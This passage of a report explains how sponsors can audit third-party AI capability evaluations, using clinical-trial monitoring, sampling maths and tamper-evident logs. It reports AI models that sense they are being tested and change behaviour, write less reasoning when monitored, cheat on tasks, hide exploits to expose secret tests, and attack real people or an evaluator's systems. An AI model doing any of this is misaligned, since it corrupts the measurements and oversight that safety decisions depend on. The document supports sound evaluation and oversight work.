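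Auditors who did not know which sites had which monitoring then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients. They counted a patient as a failure if they found at least one major violation in consent, eligibility, treatment, the assessment of outcomes or the reporting of serious adverse events, excluding problems that a monitor had already corrected. By this measure, 64.2% of patients failed at the fully checked sites and 59.2% at the sites with lighter monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the odds of failure under lighter monitoring were 0.96 times those under full checking (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). The researchers had decided beforehand that anything below 1.82 would be acceptable. Full checking took 2.7 times as much time on site as lighter monitoring.

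These figures support lighter monitoring more than they support monitoring in general. Brosteanu and colleagues had expected failures in 5% to 10% of patients and found them in 62%. Neither approach seemed to prevent violations, since sites did no better with their later patients. The researchers partly blamed needlessly complicated or ambiguous trial rules, which checking charts afterwards can't fix.

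Lighter monitoring also did worse at getting serious adverse events reported. Of the events that sites reported late or not at all, 31% were still unreported under lighter monitoring, compared with 18% under full checking. ADAMON left out high-risk trials, for which the risk-based plan would have been almost as intensive as full monitoring.

OPTIMON, a French study, addressed the same question by counting major errors in consent, eligibility, the main outcome and the reporting of serious adverse events. Klatte and colleagues combined its results with ADAMON's in a Cochrane review, *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (2021). They estimated that the risk of a major finding under risk-based monitoring was 1.03 times the risk under extensive monitoring, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.33. Regulators worldwide recommend risk-based monitoring, but the evidence for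 it is thin. The review found only eight eligible studies, even though it also covered other kinds of monitoring.

In the monitoring substudy of START, an international HIV trial, all 196 sites had central monitoring and checks by their own staff, and about half also had a yearly visit from outside monitors. Wyman Engen and colleagues (2020) counted eligibility errors, consent violations, HIV drugs outside the protocol, clinical events reported more than six months late, and fraud. They found at least one of these in 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits presumably revealed errors that stayed hidden at the other sites, so this difference need not conflict with the ADAMON results, where independent auditors looked for errors in both groups. The START visits cost more than $2 million and uncovered no fraud, and the researchers judged them of limited value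 to the trial.

An AI sponsor can reasonably conclude from this that experts should spend their time on what matters most. But the studies give no reason to skip quick automated checks. A hospital monitor needs hours to compare one patient's data with the chart, while a short program can compare every line of an evaluator's results with the logs in minutes. ADAMON's other lesson, about confusing rules, is probably the one that applies best to AI evaluations. A sponsor that defines success before the first attempt will have fewer disputed transcripts to read.

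### An 18% success rate and a 20% threshold

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out how well a new model can break into computer systems. The evaluator sets 250 tasks, such as taking control of a deliberately vulnerable website, and lets the model attempt each one 8 times, which produces 2,000 transcripts. The evaluator reports 360 successes, or 18%. Under the developer's safety policy, a rate of 20% or more triggers extra safeguards, so on these figures the developer can release the model without them.

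The threshold corresponds to 400 successes, so 40 more would reverse the decision. The table shows how many errors would reverse the decision at other reported rates, if all the errors went in the same direction.

| Reported successes | Rate | Errors that would change the decision | Share of results that would have to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 300 missed successes | 15.8% of 1,900 failures |
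| 200 | 10% | 200 missed successes | 11.1% of 1,800 failures |
| 360 | 18% | 40 missed successes | 2.4% of 1,640 failures |
| 390 | 19.5% | 10 missed successes | 0.6% of 1,610 failures |
| 440 | 22% | 41 false successes | 9.3% of 440 successes |

At 5%, nearly one in six of the reported failures would have to be wrong, which a few easy checks could rule out, but at 18% only one in 41 would have to be.

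The value of a check is roughly the chance that the decision is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, times the cost of the mistake. Suppose wrongly releasing the model without safeguards would cost $10 million, and a thorough second look would have an 80% chance of catching the error. If the sponsor sees a 10% chance that the true count is 400 or more, the second look is worth $800,000. If the evaluator had reported 5% and the sponsor put the chance at one in a thousand, the second look would be worth $8,000. These probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be off by a factor of 100 for the two cases to deserve equal effort.

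The sponsor should spend most of its time on the 1,640 reported failures, even though people naturally find successes more interesting to read. The success count in the table is already below the threshold, and correcting a false success would only lower it further, whereas finding missed successes among the failures could change the decision. The sponsor still needs to read some reported successes, since errors there would offset missed successes.

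A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to look for 40 more successes, so it should commit to rules for regrading before any results arrive. The plan could require people outside the project team to grade a second time whenever a result falls within five percentage points of the threshold, above or below. This would prevent the developer from deciding that 18% is safely low after seeing it.

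Checking the evaluator's work cannot remove the uncertainty due to chance. If the developer cares only about these 250 tasks, the margin of error from chance variation between attempts is at most about 1.7 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. If the tasks are meant to represent cybersecurity work in general, the margin could be as wide as 4.8 points, because eight attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at eight different tasks. A true rate above 20% would then be quite plausible even if the evaluator made no mistakes.

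### Six ways the result could be wrong

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers most of the relevant checks in its best-practice document. The document deals mainly with tests graded by a program or another model. Those tests are simpler than the one in this example, but many of the practices also apply to models that use tools. The network does not say which practices an evaluator short of money should put first, so the table uses the clinical method to set priorities. The scores, on the 1-to-3 scale, are guesses for this example.

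| Factor | How it could fail | Likelihood × harm × difficulty of noticing | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model version | The evaluator tests an earlier or degraded copy | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | Compare the model identifier in every log with the release version; repeat some tasks on that version |
| Elicitation | Poor prompts, missing tools or too little time hold the model back | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | The sponsor's engineers retry unsolved tasks with their own best set-up |
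| Validity of the tasks | A task is impossible or has an unintended shortcut | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | Run a known solution on every task; read transcripts from tasks with no successes or eight |
| Grading | The grader rejects real successes or accepts cheating | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | People regrade a sample without seeing the original marks |
| Containment of the test environment | The model reaches the internet or a real system | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | Test the block before each run; watch for alerts during it; scan all transcripts for outside addresses |
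| The model's awareness of being tested | The model behaves differently because it detects a test | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | No check of records; repeating tasks with and without signs of a test gives partial evidence |

Elicitation comes first because it is the part most likely to fail, and its failures are the hardest to see. Even if the transcripts are genuine and the grades correct, a better set-up might have produced more successes. Just one extra success on each of 40 of the 250 tasks would be enough to change the evaluation's conclusion. Reading transcripts helps a little, for example if they show the model repeatedly running out of time, but the convincing test is for someone else to try to get better results from the model.

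Elicitation can also inflate a score. The network says that adjusting prompts on the same items that produce the final result is one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and reporting results only on the rest. In the example, the evaluator should have tuned its prompts on tasks outside the 250, and the sponsor can ask for a list of the tuning tasks and check whether any are among the 250.

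The version of the model also deserves its high score, even though checking it takes minutes. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but explained that its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. Results can change with a later snapshot, as they did for another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reported that UK AISI tested a newer version in May, and it completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The evaluator may also receive the right version in a degraded form, for instance if someone compressed it to save computing costs. The network's remedy is to compare a few results with the developer's own scores.

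Broken tasks are easy to mistake for failures by the model. UK AISI described a cyber evaluation in which an error in the set-up made success impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get at the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. Without the alert, the task might have gone into the results as an ordinary failure.

In the running example, five broken tasks would account for 40 attempts. If the model could have solved all five every time, repairing them would bring the rate to exactly 20%. Dropping them would give 360 out of 1,960, or 18.4%. An evaluator that finds broken tasks should therefore repair and rerun them if it can.

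For grading, the sponsor should ask how often the grader misses a real success. If it misses one in ten and makes no other mistakes, 360 reported successes mean 400 real ones. The network recommends comparing automatic graders with human judgments on a representative sample. UK AISI did something similar when it tested an AI cheating monitor on cases that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as minimums. The sponsor and evaluator also need to agree beforehand how to score cheating, because the choice can greatly change the result, as it did in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

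Containment has the lowest score, but the sponsor should still check it on every run. ADAMON treated consent the same way. Even at low-risk sites, monitors confirmed that every patient enrolled so far existed and had consented. Scanning transcripts afterwards is a useful backstop if the collection is complete. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Finding a breach afterwards also does not undo it. UK AISI now monitors its runs in real time and limits internet access more tightly, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

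The checks are done in a different order from their scores. Before the main run, the evaluator can confirm the version, test the internet block and run a known solution on each task. A pilot on 25 tasks would then give the sponsor 200 transcripts for testing the grader and trying its own prompts, while changes are still easy to make. The labor-intensive second look comes after the results, and only if the rate is near the threshold.

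### When the model suspects a test

Checking records cannot catch the sixth factor, because a test log shows what the model would do for a real attacker only if the model behaves the same way in both situations.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. If 96% of patients in a clinical trial suspected they had the placebo, nobody would take their reports of feeling better or worse at face value.

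Still, the 96% measures how often the thought came up, not how often it changed what the model did. To get closer to that, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Cheema (2026) cites this figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because readers can't correct the result without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

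Other evidence on direction is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a test of behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

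OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in safety evaluations than in similar real use. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did, and a wrong description of its purpose moved the results the opposite way from a correct one. A model's guess about what the evaluator wants may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

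Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, but finding none proves little. 凤凰网 reported that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra has solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model that UK AISI tested. A model that can do this could presumably also work out that it is in a test without writing that down. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn that they are being monitored.

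When a model does remark that its situation is simulated, that may not be the real explanation for its behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a UK AISI test in which the model tried to attack real people outside the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the transcript contains a remark about a simulation.

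In the running example, a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might hold back on 40 attempts that it could have won. The rate would then be two percentage points too low, even though all 2,000 logs were accurate. Or the model might attack more freely because it believed the targets were fake, and 18% would then be too high a forecast for real use.

The sponsor can at least measure how much the result depends on the model's awareness of being tested. It could have the evaluator repeat some tasks without the clues that they are a test, and again with the test's purpose stated explicitly. If the success rate stays near 18% in both versions, awareness is less of a worry, though the model might still recognize the disguised version as a test. Only the developer can make Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use, because only it has the records of what its customers and staff ask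 the model to do.

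## Tracing reported results back to the raw records

In clinical research, source data verification (SDV) means comparing trial data with patients' charts item by item. Its earliest reported use dates from 1746, according to *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024).

In source data review, the monitor reads the patient's chart to check whether it makes sense and whether the staff followed the trial's rules. The chart might show a blood pressure of exactly 148 at every visit for six months, or a reading taken after the morning dose when the rules required one before it. Source data verification (SDV) would miss both problems because it only checks whether the database matches the chart.

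### What checking every value has found

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* measured how much data was corrected because of source data verification (SDV) in 1,168 trials. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues wrote it in 2014 for TransCelerate, a nonprofit whose members are drug companies. Staff changed 3.7% of the data for any reason after first entering it. SDV led to changes in 1.1% of the data, although visits devoted mainly to SDV can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

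Eight companies also sorted 1,376 serious audit findings by cause. They traced 39.2% to failures in source data review, where a monitor reads the record critically, and 11.4% to failures in SDV, where a monitor checks that the reported data match the record.

TransCelerate's members pay for monitoring and would save money by doing less of it. The data also couldn't separate corrections due to source data verification from those due to source data review, or important values from trivial ones. Opening the charts did seem to turn up some unreported adverse events, since hospitals recorded 7.5% of all adverse events in the first day after a monitor's visit and 11.8% in the first seven days. Someone who sees only the database can't easily tell that an event is missing from it.

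In a British cancer trial, monitors verified the important data for all 533 patients after the trial team had built its own database. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared the verified data with the team's database. The monitors found 13 patients with a different date of death, two of them wrong by a whole year, and 29 deaths missing from the team's database. The main result, a hazard ratio for survival of 1.18, was the same in both datasets.

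During source data verification (SDV), the monitors missed 35 scans and four patients whom the trial team had already identified as ineligible. Checking survival this way cost an estimated £21,400, while checking it against the national death register cost about £2,000.

Only the result for tumour shrinkage, which involves judgment, changed substantially. The new treatment's odds ratio for a response fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two databases contained different scans. The result still favoured the new treatment, but by much less.

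Most of the errors were harmless because they were clerical mistakes that affected both groups of patients about equally, so they barely changed the comparison between the groups. An AI evaluation that compares one success rate with a fixed threshold has no second group to offset the errors. Even random mistakes inflate the success count when failures greatly outnumber successes. If a grader got a random 2% of the 2,000 cybersecurity attempts wrong, it would count about 33 failures as successes and only about 7 successes as failures. A reported 360 successes would then mean a true count of about 333.

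Source data verification also cannot expose a forged source, such as GVK's copied heart tracings, because the reported data will match it. In a large European stroke trial, one site made up data on 438 patients. Tudur Smith and colleagues report that monitors visited the site but missed the fraud, which was discovered only when the data from all the sites was analysed together.

Nobody knows how many errors source data verification (SDV) misses in general. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found none that had measured its accuracy against the truth. Hamidi and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that data are correct because they were all verified.

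### A missing answer counted as a no

METR did both kinds of check when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

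Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue.

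METR read the questions and found that the survey would have been weak even if the answers had been counted perfectly. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the risk was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations and would have needed the messages themselves to trace the result all the way back.

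METR could do this much because Anthropic shared unpublished material. For the October review of a later risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could hardly have noticed a similar miscount.

### From the 18% back to the logs

In the running example, the evaluator reports 360 successes in 2,000 attempts. The sponsor can trace that figure back in six steps, starting with the cheapest:

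1. Confirm the model version and settings. A program compares the model identifier in every log with the one the developer supplied, and then checks the prompts, tools and limits against the plan. If the plan allowed four hours per attempt and the logs show the model stopping after one, the evaluator tested a weaker set-up than the sponsor ordered.
2. Count the transcripts. There should be eight for each of the 250 tasks, and the evaluator should explain any gaps, duplicates or extras. If 50 were missing and the evaluator had counted them as failures, the true number of successes could be anywhere from 360 to 410, on either side of the threshold.
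3. Recompute the totals. A short script adds up the grades in the logs, task by task, and should arrive at 360.
4. Regrade a sample blind. Someone who hasn't seen the original grades decides whether each attempt succeeded. The sample should mix reported successes with reported failures, because a reader who knows that every attempt failed will tend to see failures.
5. Read failed attempts for weak elicitation or broken tools. The grade may be right and the failure still misleading, for example if a program the model needed was never installed. Regrading can't repair such an attempt, so the evaluator has to run it again.
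6. Read successes for cheating. The model may have found the answer online or attacked the scoring program instead of the target.

The first three steps might take an engineer an afternoon. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the sponsor can use the developer's usage records for the second step, much like the death register in the cancer trial. These records usually show how many runs there were and when, even if the developer has agreed not to keep their content. An evaluator that invented five attempts or dropped a hundred would have trouble making its results match them.

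Blind regrading has good precedents in medicine. In Lane, Davis and colleagues' (2013) *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, two data managers filled in fresh forms from patients' records without looking at the originals. This took 51 minutes per patient, and they needed a fair amount of knowledge to interpret the records. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, when AstraZeneca wanted to use an academic cancer trial in an application to sell a drug, the plan included a blind review of the patients' scans by independent readers. Regrading transcripts probably takes similar expertise. A reader who doesn't know how an attack works may not recognise that the model was one command away from completing it, or that the model succeeded but reported the result in the wrong format.

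The sixth step matters even though removing false successes would only push the rate further below 20%. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. That is a failure to do the task, but in a test of hacking ability it is also hacking, and the sponsor would want to know about it whatever the grade.

Cheating may be becoming rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection. A sponsor who finds no cheating in 360 successes should take some comfort, but keep reading the records of successes in the next evaluation.

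### Scores that changed when someone read the transcripts

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which one model acts as an airline's customer service agent and another plays the customer. They studied transcripts from 13 models and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

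The test's usual score is the chance that a model gets a task right five times out of five. The models averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. They therefore averaged less than 2% on the 25 faulty tasks, so that half of the test measured almost nothing.

Part of the increase was inevitable, because the researchers started by looking for tasks that almost every model failed, and dropping such tasks always raises an average. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that make software for reading transcripts. But they checked each task by hand and published their verdicts, and a team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers also identified. The benchmark clearly had serious faults, although the exact size of the correction is debatable.

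*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an error in the opposite direction in the same family of tests. One of the ready-made agents in the official τ-Bench software had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after evaluating the agent, and they removed the agent from their analysis.

Missed successes are the greater worry for a sponsor with a reported rate of 18%. Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking of numerical answers on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing Python packages. UK AISI found that it had been recording some refusals as failures, which made models that refused to attack appear unable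 to do so.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to suspect the task or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable.

### How many failures to read

Suppose that a fraction p of the reported failures are really successes, and that the sponsor reads n of them at random. Each transcript has a chance of 1 − p of being a genuine failure, so the chance of meeting at least one mistake is:

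1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example, the decision would change if 40 of the 1,640 reported failures were actually successes, so p is about 2.4%. The formula gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in 122 transcripts.

The formula would be exact if the sponsor could draw the same transcript twice. A real reader doesn't put transcripts back, so each genuine failure read leaves a slightly higher proportion of mistakes among the rest. With K mistakes among N transcripts, the corrected chance is:

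1 − (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … (n fractions in all)

In the example, the product is 1,600/1,640 × 1,599/1,639 × … and falls just below 5% after 117 fractions, so 117 transcripts are enough. At half an hour each, they would take one person about 59 hours.

The number depends heavily on how close the result is to the threshold:

| Reported successes | Missed successes that would bring the rate to 20% | Failures to read for a 95% chance of meeting at least one |
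|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 of 1,900 failures | 18 |
| 200 | 200 of 1,800 | 26 |
| 360 | 40 of 1,640 | 117 |
| 390 | 10 of 1,610 | 416 |

The sponsor should use a random number generator to draw the sample from a complete list of transcripts that the evaluator has already handed over. If the evaluator picks the transcripts, or knows in advance which ones the sponsor will read, the calculation is no longer valid.

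Drawing single transcripts rather than whole tasks also matters, because mistakes often come from the task itself, as τ-Bench shows. Suppose the 40 missed successes are all eight attempts at each of five tasks with a faulty grader. Reading 117 failures drawn at random still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading every attempt at 15 random tasks takes about the same effort, at 120 transcripts, but has only a 27% chance of including any of the five. The surest method for this kind of fault is to read one failed attempt from every task that has one, which takes at most 250 transcripts and would catch all five.

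One missed success among the 117 doesn't establish that the rate is above 20%. Scaled up, it suggests about 14 missed successes in all and a true rate of 18.7%. But the sponsor could say with 95% confidence only that there are no more than 63 missed successes, and 40 or more would change the decision.

The next step is to find out why the grader got it wrong. For example, the model may have captured the secret code that proves a break-in, but the grading program rejected it because of an extra space. A script can then search all 1,640 failures for the same pattern, and the evaluator can regrade every match. If the mistake has no obvious cause, the sponsor has to read more failures, and possibly all of them if the result is close to the threshold.

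If the sponsor finds no mistakes in 117 transcripts, it can say with 95% confidence that the grader missed at most 39 successes, so the true success rate is at most just under 20%. That holds only if the reader would have recognised every missed success in the sample. If the grader missed 40 successes, a reader who recognises only half of those in the sample has about a 77% chance of noticing at least one. These figures also don't account for attempts that failed because of weak elicitation.

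AI models can help by reading all 1,640 failures first. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 caught 92% of the tasks that people had judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96%. But about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks that people considered sound. That rate is tolerable for a first pass, because a person only needs to spend time dismissing the false alarms. The sponsor should also read a random sample of the transcripts the AI did not flag, or it won't know what the AI missed.

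### Measuring how far graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is the percentage of attempts on which they give the same verdict. When most attempts fail, this percentage can make the graders look much more reliable than they are. Two graders who each marked a random 18% of attempts as successes would agree about 70% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

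kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the evaluator's grader and the sponsor's reader each passed 18% of a random sample of attempts, they would agree on about 70.5% of them by chance. If they actually agreed on 90%, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.705)/(1 − 0.705), or about 0.66. That is decent agreement, but much less impressive than 90% sounds.

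Real graders of difficult material often do no better. In the cancer trial, the two databases agreed on 398 of the 460 scans that both had classified (87%), for a kappa of 0.79. In the τ-Bench study, two careful teams of people, Kirgis and colleagues and the Amazon team, agreed on 41 of 50 tasks (82%), for a kappa of 0.64. Kirgis and colleagues agreed with GPT-5 on 36 tasks (72%), for a kappa of only 0.44.

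When a result is near a threshold, the sponsor also needs to know the direction of the disagreements, which kappa doesn't show. Suppose the second reader regrades 200 attempts and disagrees on ten. If five changes go each way, the total may hardly move. If all ten turn failures into successes, the evaluator's grader is too strict, and 18% is too low. The sponsor should publish the four counts behind kappa, which are how many attempts both graders passed, both failed, only the evaluator's grader passed, and only the second reader passed.

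High agreement can also mean that both graders make the same mistake. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 40 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks, but both flagged at least six tasks that the researchers had judged sound. Two people can make the same mistake too if they work from the same badly written definition of success. When graders disagree, a third person should settle the case from the transcript and write down the reason. Repeated similar disputes usually mean that the definition needs rewriting, and the graders should then apply the new version to every attempt it affects.

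### Keeping logs so that later changes show

All of these checks depend on complete, unaltered logs. Kirgis and colleagues say a log should contain everything the model received at the start, each step it took with the tool results and error messages, and its final answer. They would also keep the grader's instructions, the material it graded and its decision. Missing context often prevents a useful analysis. For instance, without the full instructions, a reader can't tell whether a shortcut broke the rules.

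To show that a log hasn't changed, the evaluator can use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character string, which changes completely if even one comma in the log changes. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the original.

The evaluator's software should calculate a hash of each attempt's transcript as soon as the attempt ends, before anyone grades it. If each new entry also includes the previous hash, deleting or inserting a transcript will break the chain. At the end of each day, the evaluator sends the list of hashes to the sponsor and to an independent timestamping service, which certifies that the list existed at that time. If the evaluator later altered a transcript to make an unwelcome success look like a failure, the transcript would no longer match the hash the sponsor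 held.

The full list of hashes for 2,000 transcripts takes up about 130 kilobytes. It reveals nothing useful about their content, so an evaluator can send it to a developer without giving away secret test questions. Ideally, both parties also keep full copies of the transcripts, because a hash can show that a file has changed but can't restore the original. Where confidentiality rules this out, they can use the sealed copy that the contract provides for instead.

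Evaluators will still need to make honest corrections. When clinical trial staff correct an entry, they leave the old one legible and add the new one with the date, their name and the reason. An evaluator that regrades an attempt should do the same, so that a reader can see both grades and who made the change.

Like SDV, a hash cannot detect a fabricated source record. If someone fabricates a transcript before the software calculates its hash, the hash will still match. The developer's usage records offer some protection when the evaluator runs the test on its own computers, but much less when an embedded evaluator works on the developer's machines, because the developer then controls both the logs and the records that could contradict them. In that case, the evaluator should watch the logging software run and take a copy of the hashes off site each day.

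## Statistical checks and blind tests of the evaluator

An invented record can match the reported data perfectly and still look unusual when compared with other records, as the blood results from Kirkman-Campbell's patients did. Central statistical monitoring compares data from all of a trial's sites to find such patterns, usually without site visits. European and American regulators both recommend it, according to *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*.

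### What statisticians look for

The method assumes that hospitals following the same rules will produce broadly similar data, and that people are bad at inventing realistic data. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs that look for too much rounding, final digits that appear too often, visits on weekends or holidays, and values too close to the average or too far from it. For example, someone who invents blood pressures might write 130 and 140 much more often than 137, and forget how much real patients' readings vary.

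Unusually tidy data can also be a warning sign. In *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, the researchers looked for centres with few missing values and few queries, and for centres that enrolled several patients on one day.

The European stroke trial in which monitors missed fraud at one centre is a good test of statistical monitoring. Blood samples from that centre had turned out to be a mixture taken from a few people. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) gave the old database to an analyst who didn't know which of the 60 centres was fraudulent. Software ran 838 tests on each centre and combined them into a single score. It flagged five centres, and the fraudulent one ranked second. Staff there had reported no minor side effects among 438 patients, and the patients'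 pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results barely varied.

The highest score went to a centre whose patients were simply older and sicker than those elsewhere.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on earlier and earlier versions of the data. The fraudulent centre already stood out in May 1991, about a year before the trial team's suspicions led to a detailed statistical assessment. That lead may be overstated, because the researchers used cleaned data and most of them worked for CluePoints, which sells this kind of monitoring.

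### How often the flags are right

Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, built five risk scores using a trial in which 9 of 109 centres had fabricated data. The scores had areas under the curve between 0.90 and 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen fraudulent centre would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 90% to 95% of the time. But they tested the scores on the same cases of fraud they had used to build them, which usually makes a method look better than it is. Their second trial contained no fabrication, so they could use it only to measure false alarms. One of the scores wrongly flagged 2 of 180 centres in that trial, according to Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*.

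Cragg and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which false alarms were a bigger problem. Doctors helped to plant invented data at 7 of a trial's 178 sites, and the statistical method flagged 6 of the 7, along with 39 honest sites. In a smaller part of the same data, it flagged 11 sites, only 3 of which contained planted data.

Fabrication is probably much rarer in ordinary trials than in these experiments. If one site in 100 fabricated data and the method performed as it did on the full 178 sites, only about one flagged site in 27 would be fraudulent. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a site, but weak grounds for accusing anyone. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of similar methods in psychology, also advises against using them as the sole evidence of fabrication.

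Cragg and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2018 and found 30 reports on methods for choosing which trial sites to check. Only 11 had usable information on whether the sites really had problems, and the reviewers concluded that no method was reliable enough for wider use. Regulators seem to have been more enthusiastic about these methods than the evidence justified, although the methods are still useful for catching obvious errors, such as a visit dated on a Sunday.

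AI evaluators could also fabricate data more convincingly than a doctor making it up by hand. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient data can be plausible enough to escape automated checks. A language model could write a believable transcript, including dead ends and error messages. Sponsors should therefore put more weight on evidence that the evaluator doesn't control, such as the developer's usage records.

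### Semler Research

Duplicated data can be easier to recognise than invented data. In a bioequivalence study, staff take blood from each volunteer several times over some hours to trace the curve of the drug's concentration as it rises and falls. Two people rarely have almost identical curves, so twenty such pairs in one study would be very hard to explain.

FDA inspectors visited Semler Research, a contract research organization in Bangalore, in September and October 2015 and found a spreadsheet on the company's server describing the substitution of blood plasma samples. In one study, according to the FDA, samples from subject 10, who had taken the comparison drug, replaced those of subject 41, who had taken the product under test. A swap like this compares a drug with itself, so a product that would have failed the study can pass.

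The inspectors asked Semler to plot the curves for the pairs in the spreadsheet. Each of subjects 41 to 60 was paired with an earlier subject, and the curves in each pair were almost identical, according to the FDA's letter to the company. Semler answered that its routine reanalysis of some samples would have failed if anyone had switched them, but the FDA disagreed. Semler then hired outside consultants, who found minor errors but no direct evidence of switching. The consultants saw the same similarities, however, and could not explain them physiologically.

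World Health Organization inspectors reached the same conclusion by comparing the curves of specific pairs. They found manipulation in at least five studies (Pharma Focus Asia, 2016). The WHO thought several employees at various levels must have cooperated (Outsourcing-Pharma, *WHO says Semler Research manipulated data and warns repeat studies may needed*, 2016). Semler's website was still advertising one of the two WHO inspections, held in January 2015, as successfully completed (Pink Sheet). A sponsor told that an evaluator has passed an audit should ask to see the auditor's report.

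The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016) told companies to repeat Semler's studies elsewhere, although the agency had found no serious safety concerns with the drugs. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EMA Suspends Drugs Due to Flawed Bioequivalence Studies* (2016) reports that the European Medicines Agency recommended suspensions that July. The suspensions affected 136 drugs, according to FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Due to Flawed Bioequivalence Studies*.

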